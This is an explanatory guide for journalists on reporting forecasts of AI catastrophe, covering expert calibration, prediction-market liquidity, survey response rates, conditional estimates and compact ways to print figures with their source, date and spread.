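Some researchers test experts before using their answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one method for this, which others have applied to volcanoes and nuclear accidents. Experts first answer questions from their field to which the organisers already know the answers. For each quantity they are asked about, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

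The organisers then score each expert on how well these estimates match the true answers and how narrow the ranges are. Narrow ranges are more informative, but only if they contain the true answer about as often as they should. In the final result, the organisers give more weight to experts with better scores and can give none to those who do very badly.

Suppose an expert answers ten such questions and the truth falls inside the 90% range only four times. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. This simplified version of Cooke's test shows how ten questions can reveal severe overconfidence.

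Nobody can test forecasters on past AI catastrophes. Organisers could ask them about next year's cybercrime losses or AI's score on a new test, but skill at those questions may not carry over. Any published score should therefore name its subject, as in "well calibrated on cybercrime", because "well calibrated" alone may lead readers to assume that the skill extends to AI catastrophes.

A record of past errors can also help correct a forecast. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares political experts with AI forecasters and prints the experts' medians next to versions corrected for pessimism. Readers can then decide whether they trust the correction. Nobody has the data to calculate a similar correction for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

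### A checklist for market prices

In a checklist for journalists reporting on prediction markets, whirligigbear recommends giving the trading volume, preferably after removing suspected wash trades, and avoiding markets with too little of it. Journalists should also report how much money is available within 5 cents of the current price, averaged over a day, and mention any unusual terms or disputed outcomes. The checklist also includes comparing exchanges, linking to the exact contract and looking into large trades from a single account.

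The checklist doesn't set a minimum size, because whirligigbear thinks that depends on how important the market is. That leaves editors with a judgement to make, and a newsroom would do better to choose a threshold before it sees a tempting price. (whirligigbear trades on Kalshi and runs a site that may earn referral fees from it, so has some interest in these markets becoming respectable.)

A test that counts the money offered within 5 cents of a market's price works badly for unlikely events. If a contract costs 3 cents, the test counts offers to sell at 7 or 8 cents, so the market could pass even if a few dollars were enough to double its price to 6 cents. For a catastrophe market, the cost of doubling the price would be more informative.

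A thin market can still be right. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, a forum post, describes a May 2023 market on whether a prominent new statement about AI risk would soon appear. Bets of about 300 mana, worth $3, made the price jump, and other traders pushed it back down. The statement did appear. The amount of money available to trade near the market price shows how easily someone could have moved it, but not whether that person had relevant information.

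The date also matters for a market price because, as Vincent points out, the last trade in a thin market may be old. A chart copied this morning could show what one person was willing to pay last week.

### The details that should travel with each number

The table combines these rules into one list of metadata. Forecasters and organisers should publish all of it, and journalists can then select what a story needs.

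| Detail | One person | Survey | Expert panel | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact event | the speaker's own words | question as asked | definition of the event | contract terms |
| Horizon | final date, or "none given" | same | same | same |
| Date | when they said it | when people answered | when people answered | time of last trade |
| Number of people | one | answers to that question | answers to that question | traders |
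| Selection | why this person is in the story | who was invited, and response rate | how organisers recruited them, and dropouts | who can trade |
| Spread | the person's own range | middle half of answers | middle half of answers | gap between buying and selling prices |
| Money near the price | none | none | none | cost of doubling the price |
| Stakes | employer, shares, reputation | payment for taking part | prizes and scoring method | real or play money |
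| Resolution | how anyone could check | usually none | rule and judge | rule, judge, and whether winners can collect |
| Track record | scored forecasts, or "none" | past surveys compared with outcomes | scores on similar questions | accuracy of similar markets |
| Condition | anything the speaker assumed | anything the question assumed | same | any condition in the contract |

One person's estimate has no sample to describe, so the most important details to report are the event, the time period and what the speaker stands to gain or lose. If a reporter changes "ten years" to "2030", readers have no other way to find out what the person meant.

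A probability from a survey should be reported with the number of people who answered that question, who they were and how many refused. Sample size alone is a poor guide to a survey's reliability. AI Impacts compares its 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%, with a later one that was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%. The larger survey has less random error, but its organisers know even less about the people who didn't respond.

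Readers also need to know whether a percentage is the share of respondents who hold a view or the probability that respondents assign to an outcome. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) has a headline in which one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but according to its summary, respondents estimated a 20% chance of something catastrophic.

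Organisers can make a similar mistake. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute changed a report that had presented experts' answers as plain probabilities, although the Institute had asked them what share of the panel would later say that a certain scenario best matched reality.

A probability from an expert panel most needs to be reported with how the experts were chosen, how much their estimates varied, and any condition on the estimates. A University of Queensland press release (2026) on the study of 272 experts reports that they gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. With practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five, so a headline that left out the condition could use either 18 or five.

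The spread of individual forecasts shows whether the middle one represents a shared view. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a Metaculus forecast of a 50% chance that an extreme AI disaster, if one happened, would wipe out most of humanity. The lower and upper quantiles of individual forecasts were 15% and 87.5%. Many forecasters leaned strongly one way or the other, but readers who saw only the 50% might think the group agreed that the odds were even.

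Small groups can publish every answer. Samotsvety (2024) lists four forecasts of the chance of a third world war, 10%, 10%, 40% and 12%, and combines them into 15% using the geometric mean (the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together). A reader who prefers another average can work out that the ordinary mean is 18% and the median 11%.

For a prediction market, the crucial details are the amount of money offered near the current price, the stakes and the resolution rule. The resolution rule also matters for any other forecast that someone will later score. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count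 because the models had already been released. Someone who had read only "a 50% chance that a government restricts an AI model" would have thought the forecast had come true.

### Four figures rewritten

Hubinger's estimate needs his name, employer, exact event and full ten years. A newspaper could print:

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036. This was a personal judgement, and he published no calculation for it.

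A second sentence could mention the company's coming share sale and add that, as TechSpot (2026) reported, he is worried about future self-improving AI, not current models. That worry explains his estimate but isn't a condition on it, so the estimate shouldn't be reported as "10% if AI improves itself".

The 5% from the 2023 survey comes from several questions. The most general question about extinction had no deadline. Grace and colleagues report 1,321 answers to it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and since no answer can be below zero, the top of that range must be at least 19%.

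In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to ever cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer among the 1,321 respondents was 5%, but at least a quarter said 19% or more. Only 15% of those invited took the survey.

This is long for a newspaper, and an editor would probably split it in two. The phrase "middle answer" should stay, because the average was a different number, 16%.

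The expert panel's 2% has a precise event and a date, but most readers will need to know how much it depends on AI progress:

In May and June 2026, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. The median estimate was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

The journalist should also ask the Institute how many experts answered and how widely their answers varied, or tell readers that this information is missing. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The range of the experts' single best guesses would therefore understate their uncertainty.

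For the market price, the best-known question on Manifold gives this sentence, to which a newspaper should add the date when it checked the price:

The odds in a play-money market on the website Manifold, with 1,105 bettors, implied a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, although nobody who bet on extinction could collect if it happened.

Written out like this, the number seems to add so little that a newspaper could reasonably leave it out. G. Elliott Morris, who used to run FiveThirtyEight, told Columbia Journalism Review that "absolutely no one has to be reporting" the odds from betting markets. His statement applies to this market, though it is too sweeping for a heavily traded market on next month's events.

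### What survives when people repeat a figure

Later writers will shorten even a careful first report. Less than two weeks after Hubinger's post, The Irish Times published a column, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), and asked in the headline whether there was any point in having a pension. The figure is probably Hubinger's. If so, the headline left out his name and the words "more than", and shortened the period from ten years to about four.

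A separate paragraph of caveats is easy to cut. The essential details have a better chance if they are part of the same phrase as the number, so the shortest version should keep the source, the event and the date together:

| Figure | Shortest version |
|---|---|
| Hubinger | One Anthropic researcher: over 10% chance AI kills everyone by 2036 |
| 2023 survey | AI researchers' median in 2023: 5% chance AI ever causes extinction or similar |
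| Expert panel | Expert panel's median: 2% chance AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 |
| Manifold | Play-money bettors: 5% chance AI wipes out humanity before 2030 |

Each of these would fit in a headline or a post. "One" shows that Hubinger's number comes from a single person, and "play-money" shows that the bettors weren't staking real money. A calendar year is also safer than "the next decade", which several journalists confused with the end of the current decade. Nobody has tested whether these versions would be repeated more accurately, but a newsroom could easily find out by checking how other outlets repeat a few of them.

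If there is room for one more detail, it should usually be the spread. Sentinel, a team that publishes forecasts about global emergencies, writes its probabilities in the form "3.4% (0.1% to 15%)". Another forecast in the same issue is 65% (59% to 70%). The ranges take up almost no space and show that the first number is much less settled than the second.

The source can also include the caveat in the quotation, so that a journalist who cuts it has to do so deliberately. Harford reports that when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

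### Whether detail makes readers trust a number less

In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that telling people how uncertain a number is only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source. The experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty, and those who saw the statement noticed the uncertainty. Most of the drop in trust came when the uncertainty was expressed in words, so a numerical range seems the safer choice for editors who worry about losing readers' trust.

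These experiments were about facts, not forecasts of disaster, so readers who accept a narrow range around an immigration figure might react differently to a forecast that could be 0.1% or 15%.

Telling people that the evidence itself is weak has a clearer effect. During the Covid pandemic, Claudia Schneider and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,140 Americans saw a graphic about how well eye protection prevented infection. People who were told the evidence was low quality trusted it less, and thought eye protection was less effective, than people who were told nothing about its quality. In one experiment, they were also less willing to use eye protection than people who were told the evidence was high quality.

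A label such as "low confidence" would probably make some readers less worried about AI. But leaving out the label also influences readers, because they seem to assume that the evidence is good. People who read nothing about the quality of the evidence reacted much like those who read that it was high. If the evidence is weak, an honest report should lead readers to trust the number somewhat less.

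A more serious worry is that people who want to dismiss a risk will use the details selectively. They could say that "only 15% replied" to a survey, which sounds damning without context. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Based on that analysis, the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would be about 10%. The low rate is still a weakness, but readers can judge it better if they know what is normal.

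Details can also mislead readers when they aren't explained. AI Impacts showed the question about extinction within 100 years to about a quarter of the respondents, chosen at random, and showed the rest other versions. Some critics saw how few had answered it and concluded that the others had skipped it. A short explanation ("a random quarter saw this question") would have prevented the mistake.

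It also helps to say which way an error could go, because a reader who learns only that a number is unreliable may assume that the true risk is smaller. Non-response might have made the survey's result too high or too low, and a thin market can be wrong in either direction.

### When there is no track record

A forecaster of AI catastrophe will have to leave the most useful field in the table, track record on the question, blank. *Appendix A*, a template for survey researchers submitting articles to a journal, lists the details AAPOR requires and tells authors to state when one doesn't apply and why. A report on p(doom) could follow this sensible rule in one sentence: "No forecaster has a track record on this question, because no such event has happened."

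A report of a low estimate, like a report of a high one, should say what the forecasters' track record covers. The superforecasters who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 earned their title on short-range questions, mostly about other subjects. A newspaper that calls them "forecasters with a proven record" should add what the record is for. Otherwise readers will think it shows that they are accurate on questions like this one, which nobody has been able to test.
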